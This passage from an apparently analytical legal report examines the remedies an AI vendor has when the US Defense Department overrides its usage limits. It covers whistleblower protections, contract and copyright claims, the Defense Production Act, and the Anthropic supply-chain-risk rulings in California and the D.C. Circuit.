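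Company statements come out faster, but the company chooses what goes into them. OpenAI published extracts from its agreement within days and said the deal had "better guarantees" than earlier agreements, including Anthropic's. Outsiders could not check this comparison without the full text of both contracts. In March, The Intercept said it could not verify OpenAI's promise on intelligence agencies because the company had not released the contract.

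Information has sometimes come from leaks, most obviously about Google's agreement. Leaks can be unreliable, since an anonymous source may have seen only part of a document or have an interest in how it is perceived. In the Anthropic dispute, The Information published a leaked memo that Amodei had written to his staff on 27 February, in which he dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The government then put the article into the court record to support its designation, though nothing suggests that officials knew of the memo when they made the decision.

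A federal judge barred the department's new press restrictions, but in April 2026 the D.C. Circuit let it keep requiring escorts for journalists in its building during its appeal, according to Law360's *NEW YORK TIMES COMPANY et al v. DEPARTMENT OF DEFENSE et al*. At a hearing in June, Law360 reported, Judge Paul Friedman said he had seen nothing to connect free movement in the building with leaks of classified information. Escorts are more likely to discourage the casual conversations from which a reporter learns that a document exists than to stop someone from sending it electronically.

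### Whistleblowers

The law protects some employees from reprisals, such as dismissal, for reporting an override. How much protection they have depends on who employs them and whom they tell.

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most of the department's civilian staff when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell a journalist if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. Classified information has to go through approved channels, chiefly an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates reprisals. The act does not cover employees of intelligence agencies such as the NSA, who have separate protections for reports made through official channels. Another statute protects members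 of the armed forces who report to Congress, inspectors general or the chain of command, among others.

The main law protecting vendors' employees who report wrongdoing is 10 U.S.C. 4701. It covers employees of contractors and subcontractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the officials who manage the contract, or some managers at their own company. It does not protect disclosures to the press, and it excludes most disclosures about work for intelligence agencies.

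The statute may also not cover some AI developers. It refers to contracts and grants, but the law authorising other transaction agreements defines them as something other than contracts and grants. A company that had fired an engineer could therefore argue that the protection did not apply. A court might well reject such a literal reading, but an engineer deciding whether to speak up cannot count on that.

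An employee would also have to show that the override was the kind of wrongdoing these laws cover. If the vendor agreed to drop a limit and the new use is lawful, nobody has broken a rule. An engineer who believed a model was too unreliable to choose targets could reasonably report a danger to public safety, but one who objected to lawful analysis of purchased data about Americans would have a much weaker claim, however serious the objection. A secret breach of the vendor's terms falls somewhere in between, because a breach of contract is not necessarily illegal.

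Since January 2026, California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. But the state's definition of such a risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so the law offers little protection to an employee worried about a military customer.

Anyone who gives classified information to the press risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. They can also lose the security clearance their job depends on. Employees can more safely discuss general questions that don't require them to reveal secrets. For example, the D.C. Circuit docket shows that OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

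### What the department could safely publish

The department has good reasons to keep many details secret. An enemy who knew which unit used a model, and which requests the model no longer refused, could guess at the unit's methods or plant false data for it to find. Details that look harmless on their own, such as the name of a vendor, the date of an amendment and the location of the work, might together identify a secret programme.

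Those reasons are much weaker for general categories. Anyone can read in the court's order that Anthropic's policy for defence users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In a public strategy document, Hegseth tells officials to remove usage restrictions in general. An adversary would probably gain little from learning that officials had followed that strategy by removing, say, three restrictions on surveillance in a particular year.

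The Defense Department could publish a yearly table of the vendor limits it had removed from AI systems. The table would give the type of use, whether the change was to a contract, a filter or the model itself, and whether the vendor had agreed. Where a small number might reveal a single programme, the department could give a range or delay publication. Intelligence agencies already publish figures on more sensitive subjects. Since 2014 they have released yearly estimates of how many foreigners they target under Section 702, a law that lets them collect communications with the help of American companies. Companies can also publish the number of national security demands they receive, in broad ranges.

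A count of changes, however, doesn't show how much each one matters. One "any lawful use" clause can remove every restriction in a usage policy, yet it would appear in the table as one change, while a vendor's dozen adjustments to a single troublesome filter would appear as twelve. Readers would need the wording of the usage terms to interpret the numbers, and the department could publish that too, leaving out any classified annex. OpenAI has already published some of its own terms, and the department has not publicly objected.

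The strongest objection to publishing the terms is commercial. Each vendor would see what its rivals had conceded or kept, and might demand the best terms on offer. Companies could also face a backlash like the one OpenAI met in March, and some might decide that military work was not worth the trouble. The department would consider that a real loss, and it may be right. But voters and customers would be reacting to terms the company had accepted, and protecting a company from that reaction is not a valid reason to classify information.

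## A vendor's remedies when its limits are overridden

If a defence agency uses a vendor's model against the agreed terms, the vendor can usually claim money but can rarely get a judge to stop the use. Under sovereign immunity, a company can sue the United States only where Congress has consented, and for breach of contract and copyright infringement it has consented to little more than compensation. No AI developer is known to have brought such a claim against the Defense Department. The closest precedents involve ordinary software that the Navy and a military health programme copied far more than they had paid for.

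### When a usage policy binds the government

An agency that buys commercial software generally accepts the seller's usual licence if the terms are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses*, a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley, describes how CiyaSoft won a case on that basis over the licence it had supplied with its CDs. Wiley still advised other sellers to write their licence into the contract rather than count on the same result.

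An AI vendor has more reason than most vendors to follow that advice. A government lawyer could cite Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum to argue that a policy posted on a vendor's website doesn't meet the government's needs and never became binding. That argument is much weaker against a limit in an agreement that both sides signed.

The contract may also give the department more freedom than the vendor realises. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* examines guidance from August 2025 on the intellectual property rights that contracting officers should seek in AI systems. The department wants to be able to modify and upgrade a system for as long as it is in service, with or without the original developer. It has good reason to want this, because it has had trouble maintaining aircraft and vehicles whose technical data it had no right to use. But a vendor that grants a broad right to modify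 a model may also be allowing the department to retrain it to refuse less.

### A claim for breach of contract

If a vendor with an ordinary procurement contract learns that a command has used its model for surveillance the contract prohibits, it can bring a claim against the department under the Contract Disputes Act. The vendor must first send a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, and must certify any claim above $100,000. For a claim that size, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for a decision. If the officer rejects the claim or doesn't answer in time, the vendor can go to a board of contract appeals or the US Court of Federal Claims. The vendor has six years to submit its claim from when it knew or should have known of the breach, which helps vendors that find out late.

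Under the Tucker Act, the Court of Federal Claims can award money in contract cases but, with narrow exceptions, cannot order an agency to keep a promise. Suing in a federal district court seldom helps, because judges there dismiss claims that are essentially about a contract, so a company needs some other legal right to rely on. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), for example, the D.C. Circuit let a company sue to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data because the company relied on trade secrets law. An AI vendor whose only objection comes from its usage policy has no comparable legal right.

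The vendor can ask the contracting officer to interpret the disputed clause, then appeal the answer to a board or the court, which can declare what the clause forbids. Although such a ruling is not an order, most officials would probably comply with it, and it may be worth more to a vendor than damages.

Damages are poorly suited to this kind of breach. They are meant to put the vendor where it would have been if the department had followed the contract, but a department that paid full price for a model has not deprived the vendor of any fee by using it for a prohibited purpose. The vendor's real losses might be staff who resign or customers who leave after its model is linked to a surveillance scandal. Those losses are hard to prove, and courts often consider them too remote from the contract. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but no such term is public.

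Secrecy could defeat even a strong claim. In 1991 the department cancelled its contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers. The companies argued in their defence that the government had withheld secret information they needed to build it. The Supreme Court decided in 2011 that when state secrets prevent a court from resolving such a defence, the court should leave both sides as they were when the suit began. A vendor that accused the department of breaking its terms in a classified operation could recover nothing for the same reason.

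Trope points out that the standard disputes clause, which is compulsory in ordinary defence contracts, requires a vendor to keep working, or "proceed diligently", until the dispute is over. A vendor that stopped would probably be in breach itself, and the department would record the stoppage in the performance file that officials consult before awarding new contracts. Commercial customers seldom get such a promise from their suppliers, and it takes away a software company's most obvious leverage, the threat of cutting off the service.

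### Other transaction agreements and sales through a partner

The Contract Disputes Act normally doesn't apply to other transaction agreements, such as the department's 2025 prototype deals with AI developers. The parties therefore write their own dispute procedure, often a negotiation followed by a decision from a senior official. The vendor can probably still sue afterwards under the Tucker Act, because it covers any contract with the United States, but there have been few cases.

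The main advantage for a vendor is that no rule obliges it to keep working during a dispute. It can negotiate a right to suspend the service if the department breaks a limit. OpenAI says it could end its contract for such a breach, and such a term is easier to obtain in an other transaction agreement. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) draws on a survey and interviews of business leaders at AI firms and concludes that they prefer negotiated, flexible contracts to ones governed by unfamiliar regulations. The department has made these agreements less attractive by insisting on a standard "any lawful use" clause.

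Anthropic was in a different position because the department used Claude Gov through partners such as Palantir. As a rule, only the parties to a contract can sue on it. The Food and Drug Administration bought Avue Technologies' software through a reseller, Carahsoft. Avue argued that it could sue because its user licence, incorporated into Carahsoft's contract, was itself a contract with the government. A board dismissed the case in 2022. According to Crowell & Moring's *Just Trust Me on This* (2024), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in government contract cases, ruled that a serious allegation of such a contract was enough to get a hearing. National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Opens the Door for Software Companies Selling Through Resellers* (2024) advised companies to read further before filing, since Avue still had to prove that the contract existed.

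A vendor could also ask its partner to bring the claim, but the partner would have to be liable to the vendor for the breach and willing to sue an important customer. Otherwise, the vendor could sue the partner. This is the one contract claim in which a judge might plausibly stop a use, because Anthropic's partners had agreed to its usage policy for defence work and an ordinary court can issue orders to a private company. It is still unlikely to succeed, because the partner may have had no more control over military users than the vendor did, and few judges would want to order a contractor to switch off a system in the middle of an operation.

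### Copyright claims and the Bitmanagement case

Copyright gives a vendor a claim against the government even if the two have no contract. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), a copyright owner can recover "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims if the government infringes. According to the text published by the US Copyright Office, this is the owner's "exclusive action", even when the infringer is a contractor acting with the government's authorisation or consent. The vendor therefore cannot use copyright to get a court order against such a contractor. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026) describes how the parallel rule for patents protected AeroVironment, which built a Mars helicopter for NASA, from a suit by two inventors.

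The best guide to what such a claim is worth is the case of Bitmanagement, a German company that makes software for viewing three-dimensional graphics. The Navy wanted its program, BS Contact Geo, for a virtual-reality tool that showed staff the layout of naval bases. In 2008 the Navy bought 100 single-computer licences through a reseller. In 2012 the two sides changed to a floating licence, which let the Navy install the program widely as long as no more than 20 people used it at once. A tracking program called Flexera was supposed to enforce that limit. From 2013 the Navy installed the software on more than 429,000 computers, and Flexera did not restrict the number of users.

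Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost at trial. On appeal, the Federal Circuit accepted in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021) that emails between the company and the Navy amounted to an implied licence to copy the software, although the two had deliberately avoided a direct contract. But the judges held that the licence depended on the Navy using Flexera. The Navy had not met that condition, so its copies infringed Bitmanagement's copyright.

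The company then asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400, less than 0.2 per cent of that. It considered what price the two sides would have negotiated in 2013, just before the infringement began, and concluded that they would have based it mainly on use. On that basis, the Navy would have bought 597 more individual licences at $200 each ($119,400) and 100 floating licences at $350 each ($35,000).

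The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). In 2013 the company's revenue was falling by about half each year, free alternatives existed, and the Navy was one of its most important customers, so the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position. The trial judge was attracted to the argument that having the program on nearly half a million computers was a convenience worth paying for, but Bitmanagement weakened its case by never putting a figure on that convenience. The court also had to estimate one year's use because the Navy had kept logs for only part of the period.

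A more recent case involved larger sums but had a similar outcome. *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), which the Federal Circuit decided in July, concerned software for combining military and veterans' health records. The government had turned off the software's tools for detecting unauthorised copies because they were a security risk on its networks, and was responsible for checking its own compliance. In 2015 it paid about $1.7 million for 168 processor licences it admitted to having used without permission. The trial court later found that the true excess was 290,334. The court also imposed sanctions of about $1.1 million because an official had ordered the deletion of all the copies at a government test centre during the settlement talks.

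4DD asked for more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million. The appeal judges partly set aside that award because the trial judge had let the government benefit from hindsight about the project's later cancellation. They also ruled out extra damages for wilful infringement. *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (Wiley, 2026) explains that the new calculation could raise the award considerably or leave it unchanged. In September, Lyskawa reported in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (2026) that 4DD had asked the full court to reconsider.

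Both rulings treat infringement by the government as something close to a forced sale, in which the agency takes a licence and a court sets the price afterwards. This is an odd remedy for an AI vendor like Anthropic, which refused to sell its model for mass surveillance rather than seeking a better price. A court would have to estimate what Anthropic would have charged if it had been willing to sell. If rival vendors supplied models for "any lawful use" at about the same price as Claude with its limits, a government expert could argue that the extra permission was worth nothing. The vendor might then fall back on the statutory minimum of $750.

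### Whether a forbidden purpose is infringement or only breach

Bitmanagement's claim was about the number of users, whereas a vendor like Anthropic objects to what the users are doing. It is much less clear that copyright law covers that. In the 2021 decision, the Federal Circuit distinguished conditions, which define what the licence permits, from covenants, which are promises the customer makes in return for the licence, such as a promise to pay. A customer that breaks a covenant has breached the contract but not infringed copyright. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly meant it as a condition.

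Anthropic would have some good evidence that its two limits were conditions. The court found the use of Flexera to be a condition because Bitmanagement would have had no reason to make the deal without it. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that removing its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and it gave up its government business rather than drop them. A vendor could strengthen this argument with a licence that ends permission to copy and run the model as soon as anyone uses it for a prohibited purpose.

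Even a clearly drafted limit may not support a claim for copyright infringement. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned World of Warcraft players who used automated programs that the game's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the rights that copyright protects, such as copying or adapting the work. The judges worried that software companies could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement. Using a properly installed model to choose targets, against the vendor's terms, looks much like what those players did. The Federal Circuit is not bound by that decision, but its own leading cases have involved copying, modifying or distributing software, so it would have to go further than it has before to treat a forbidden use alone as infringement.

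A court would probably treat use for a forbidden purpose only as a breach of contract, not as copyright infringement. But if the agency had no right to modify a model and retrained it to remove its refusals, the vendor could argue that changing the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) created an unauthorised adaptation. A vendor therefore has a better copyright claim when an agency removes a technical safeguard than when it ignores a usage policy, though the policy may protect against the more serious harm.

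Even the better claim is uncertain, because US copyright protects human authorship and an automated process produces a model's weights. If the weights are unprotected, the vendor could rely only on copyright in the surrounding software. Section 1498 also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, according to the text on Justia, which could bar a claim over a model that runs on servers at an overseas base. The vendor could not rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act either, which prohibits breaking digital locks on protected works, because the Federal Circuit held in 2008 that the government had not consented to suits under it.

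### Refusing to renew, update or support

Many vendors would get more from withdrawing their cooperation than from suing. After more than 3,000 employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google completed the contract, which it probably had no right to cancel, and then declined to seek follow-on work. Trope recounts that within three years Google had won other defence contracts and part of a large CIA cloud contract. A vendor that tried the same today would have to consider that the department might exclude it, which it did not do to Google.

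Withholding new versions puts more pressure on the department, because only the developer can supply the latest models that Hegseth wants. But this works best against uses that need the best available model. Last year's model may be good enough for an agency that wants to combine purchased datasets on Americans.

Ending support matters less if a partner does most of the daily work. It would still cause problems over time, as networks change and nobody at the developer is available to diagnose faults. The six-month phase-out of Claude suggests that the department could not easily manage an abrupt break. Lawfare reported that Anthropic would continue to provide services during that period.

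None of these measures affects a model that the government already has. A model consists of files that run on whatever computers hold them, without any connection to the developer. A developer could in theory build in an expiry date, but NSPM-11 would require agencies to refuse it. If the licence ended, an agency that kept running the model would have no permission at all, so the vendor would not need to argue about conditions. But the model would work just as well as before, and the vendor would still be suing for money. A cloud service is the exception, because the company that runs it can stop it if its contract allows.

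### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

A vendor can withhold its work only if the government cannot compel it to supply that work. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence, a term that now includes many civilian emergencies. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) listed uses including COVID-19 supplies, baby formula, and gas and electricity for California. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complained that administrations of both parties keep expanding the definition of national defence.

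The day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed the threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He explained that Title I of the Act allows the president to put defence orders at the front of a company's queue, to require a company to accept a contract, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials routinely use the first power, but it would have been little help against Anthropic because the department wanted different terms, not faster service. The allocation power has hardly been used since the Korean War, so there is little case law on how far it extends.

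The government could have demanded Claude without the two contractual limits. In the government's favour, the model itself would not change, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that it sells no version of Claude without those limits, and that the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand a product that a company doesn't make. Federal regulations normally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its established terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favoured the government.

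A demand to retrain Claude without its refusals would be harder to defend. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argued that training shapes how a model reasons, so removing the safeguards produces a different system whose behaviour is hard to predict. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of reading broad powers into ambiguous statutes, and in 2016 a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, though the FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is expression and that the First Amendment protects it from being forced to express values it rejects, a question the courts have not settled.

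There is a reasonable policy case for some power to compel vendors. If a single company controlled a technology the country needed in a war, few people would want its terms of service to determine how the technology was used. But the department had other vendors, so it is hard to call compulsion necessary. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make the company produce something it considered unsafe.

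The Act is also most useful to the department for demanding that a vendor retrain a model, which is the demand courts are most likely to reject. The department needs the vendor's cooperation to get a retrained or newer model. It doesn't need an order to get past a purely contractual limit on a model it already holds, because it can ignore the limit and risk a modest award of damages.

A company that wilfully disobeys an order faces criminal penalties, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for individuals. Bullock thought the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. A district court could block the order because the company would be arguing that it went beyond the statute or the Constitution, not that the government had broken a contract. In that respect, openly compelled vendors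 are better off than those whose terms an agency quietly ignores. But the company would need to act quickly, because a later victory might help little once it had handed over a retrained model.

Compliance also brings some legal protection. Under section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The protection was designed mainly for companies that let down other customers to fill defence orders. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court read it as protecting companies from liability, not as promising that the government would pay their costs. An AI vendor could try to use it against a customer whose service suffered, or against someone injured by the model. The vendor's argument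 would be much weaker if it had given in to a threat before any order existed, so a vendor that expects serious harm from an override has a reason to insist on a formal order.

No order to an AI developer under the Act had become public by early December 2026. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, and by 27 February, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped it in favour of the supply chain designation. In June, Michael Cadenazzi, the official responsible for industrial policy, described a different interest in the Act. He said the department wanted voluntary agreements that would let companies work together on supply problems without breaking competition law (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The extension in force at the time of the threat ran only through September 2026, so any new order under Title I would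 depend on Congress having renewed the power.

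## Court challenges by a vendor excluded for keeping its limits

A court can overturn a government decision to exclude a vendor, but a vendor whose terms the government ignores can usually get only money. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March 2026, ten days after Hegseth announced that he would exclude it. It filed in both places because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes that send challengers to different courts. It won the San Francisco case in August and lost the Washington case in September.

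### The two supply chain statutes

Congress created the power in 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it was concerned that an enemy could tamper with the department's computer systems, which came from a global industry, before they were delivered. The department's first instructions for using the power, from 2012, described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The other power, in 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. The comparison below is based on how the US District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit described the two statutes.

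| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the class of purchasing actions the agency may take |
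| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute before the exclusion | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Reach | Supplies for the department's national security systems, including through subcontractors | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Court of review | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |

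National security systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and inside weapons. Section 3252 does not cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally while carrying out a contract, and it does not give the defence secretary power over other agencies' purchases. Hegseth announced on 27 February that defence contractors could not do unrelated business with the excluded company, but neither statute lets the secretary forbid this.

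The department's regulations add a safeguard to section 3252. The under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk before the secretary decides, so the judgment should come from someone whose job is to study hostile powers.

### The California case

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. According to the district court, defence contractors had already begun reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many were looking for a way to drop it. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company. One partner had switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

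The injunction restored the status quo from before the announcement. It did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Summary judgment is a ruling made without a trial when the important facts are undisputed.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for what it says on public matters. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken the same steps anyway. Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's documents. Michael's memorandum of 2 March, for example, listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

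The government replied that it had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin pointed out that it had also tolerated the usage restrictions for two years, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government's lawyers had also written that the department feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, which she took as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing. She may have read too much into that statement, since the department could reasonably fear such changes more from a vendor that had refused its terms than from one that had accepted them.

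When the government acts as an employer or a customer, it has more freedom to react to speech, and courts weigh the speaker's interest against the government's need to get its work done. Lin held that this balancing test didn't apply, because a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies go far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under it too. When she asked at the hearing whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

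The Fifth Amendment's due process clause entitles a company to a hearing when the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for public contracts. Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a laser-sensor maker that the department had labelled a "Chinese military company". Unless there is real urgency, the government must first show such a company its unclassified evidence and let it respond.

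Anthropic would have had a good answer, because it could quickly have corrected Michael's belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

The district court read section 3252 as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not an open refusal to accept contract terms. Judge Lin wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly. The department could also have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions, with Anthropic's help.

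The government argued that ordinary powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had never raised this concern, and that existing rules stop contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a supplier the government has barred. But those rules exempt standard commercial products, and an AI model sold to the general public might well count as one, so the government may have had a better argument than its own paperwork shows.

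The government conceded that it had made procedural errors but argued that they were harmless. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although the regulations give that task to the under secretary for intelligence. He explained that his office had taken over AI assessments after reorganisations in 2025, but he did not claim that anyone had changed the regulation. Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered one. Lin did not accept that the errors were harmless, because Hegseth might have decided differently with better information, and Congress might have intervened if the notices had contained the discussion the statute requires.

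She also found that the official reasons looked like a pretext. Michael's memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions. Meanwhile, the government was talking to Anthropic about its new model, Mythos. According to news reports cited in the judgment, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, started using Mythos in the spring.

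### What the California judgment gave Anthropic

Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the measures were unlawful, an order setting aside the designation and Hegseth's announcement, and a permanent injunction. She left the exact terms to a separate order. She considered the injunction necessary because cancelling the designation would not stop agencies from returning to Trump's ban or finding another way to retaliate. The government asked her to let Hegseth reconsider the designation while it stayed in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done for Hesai. She refused because Hesai had shown only procedural errors, whereas the department had no power to make this designation.

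Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had no constitutional power to order the ban. She also rejected one statutory claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

The judgment protects a vendor from punishment but doesn't entitle it to a sale. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even a complete victory in this case could not have forced the department to buy Claude or honour Anthropic's two limits.

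Lin also gave weight to the fact that the government had complied with her March injunction for five months without identifying any damage to national security. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the section 4713 exclusion was in force for nearly all of that time. The department could keep removing Claude under that statute while the injunction blocked it from acting under the other.

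In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised the judgment from the government's side. He agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Lin said little about that uncertainty, partly because she read section 3252 as unrelated to it.

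### The D.C. Circuit case

In Washington, Anthropic asked for an emergency order to suspend the section 4713 exclusion until the court ruled. In its opening brief, Anthropic (2026) treated Hegseth's social media post as part of the decision under review, along with the formal notice and determination dated 3 March.

Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused the emergency order on 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explained that they left the merits for later and weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of judges interfering in how the department obtains AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly, with oral argument on 19 May.

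Henderson had joined that order, but at the argument she made clear she thought the government was wrong on the law. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she saw no evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". By then the government had fallen back on the fear that future models might contain hidden limits, as it had in California.

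On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao.

The main dispute was over the word "manipulate". According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled some tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Katsas concluded that section 4713 covers such restrictions because building them into a model manipulates its design and operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk.

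Anthropic argued that words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the definition show that Congress meant hostile conduct. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explained that the majority disagreed because it found that "manipulate" does not consistently imply a bad motive. The definition uses that word twice, once for what the person does to the product and once for the effect on how the product works. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported, but he held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

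Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). She would have ruled for Anthropic on that ground, so she did not reach the free speech claim.

The text gives the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and a person can "extract data" without malice. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and "or otherwise manipulate" follows a list of things that spies and saboteurs do. The majority's reading also covers a great deal of ordinary business. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under that reading they all manipulate their products.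 Henderson's reading seems closer to the problem Congress was trying to solve, though the majority's is a possible reading of the words.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduced the majority's reasoning on free speech. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department included it in a $200 million award in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI in January 2026, and acted only after the talks broke down. Katsas treated Hegseth's insults as rhetoric and wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

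The due process claim failed because the department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest them. Section 4713 allows notice after an exclusion in urgent cases, and Hegseth had formally found that the case was urgent. The department sent Anthropic its decision on reconsideration in early June, and later that month the court joined the company's second petition to its first.

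Anthropic had pointed out that the department claimed an emergency while requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because removing a model from live operations overnight could be dangerous. But if the department could safely use Claude until September, it could probably have waited a week in March to hear from Anthropic first.

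### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different definitions. Section 3252 requires an adversary but section 4713 does not, so a company can fall under section 4713 without falling under section 3252. According to myMotherLode, the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with the result in California. Lin's court is in the Ninth Circuit, so a D.C. Circuit ruling does not bind her.

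The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile because both courts were describing the same few weeks. They differ partly because the courts were judging different actions. Lin had to consider a government-wide ban and a boycott, neither of which the department needed to settle a contract dispute. Katsas considered only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, for which a refused contract term is a more natural explanation. The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that the speech caused the exclusion.

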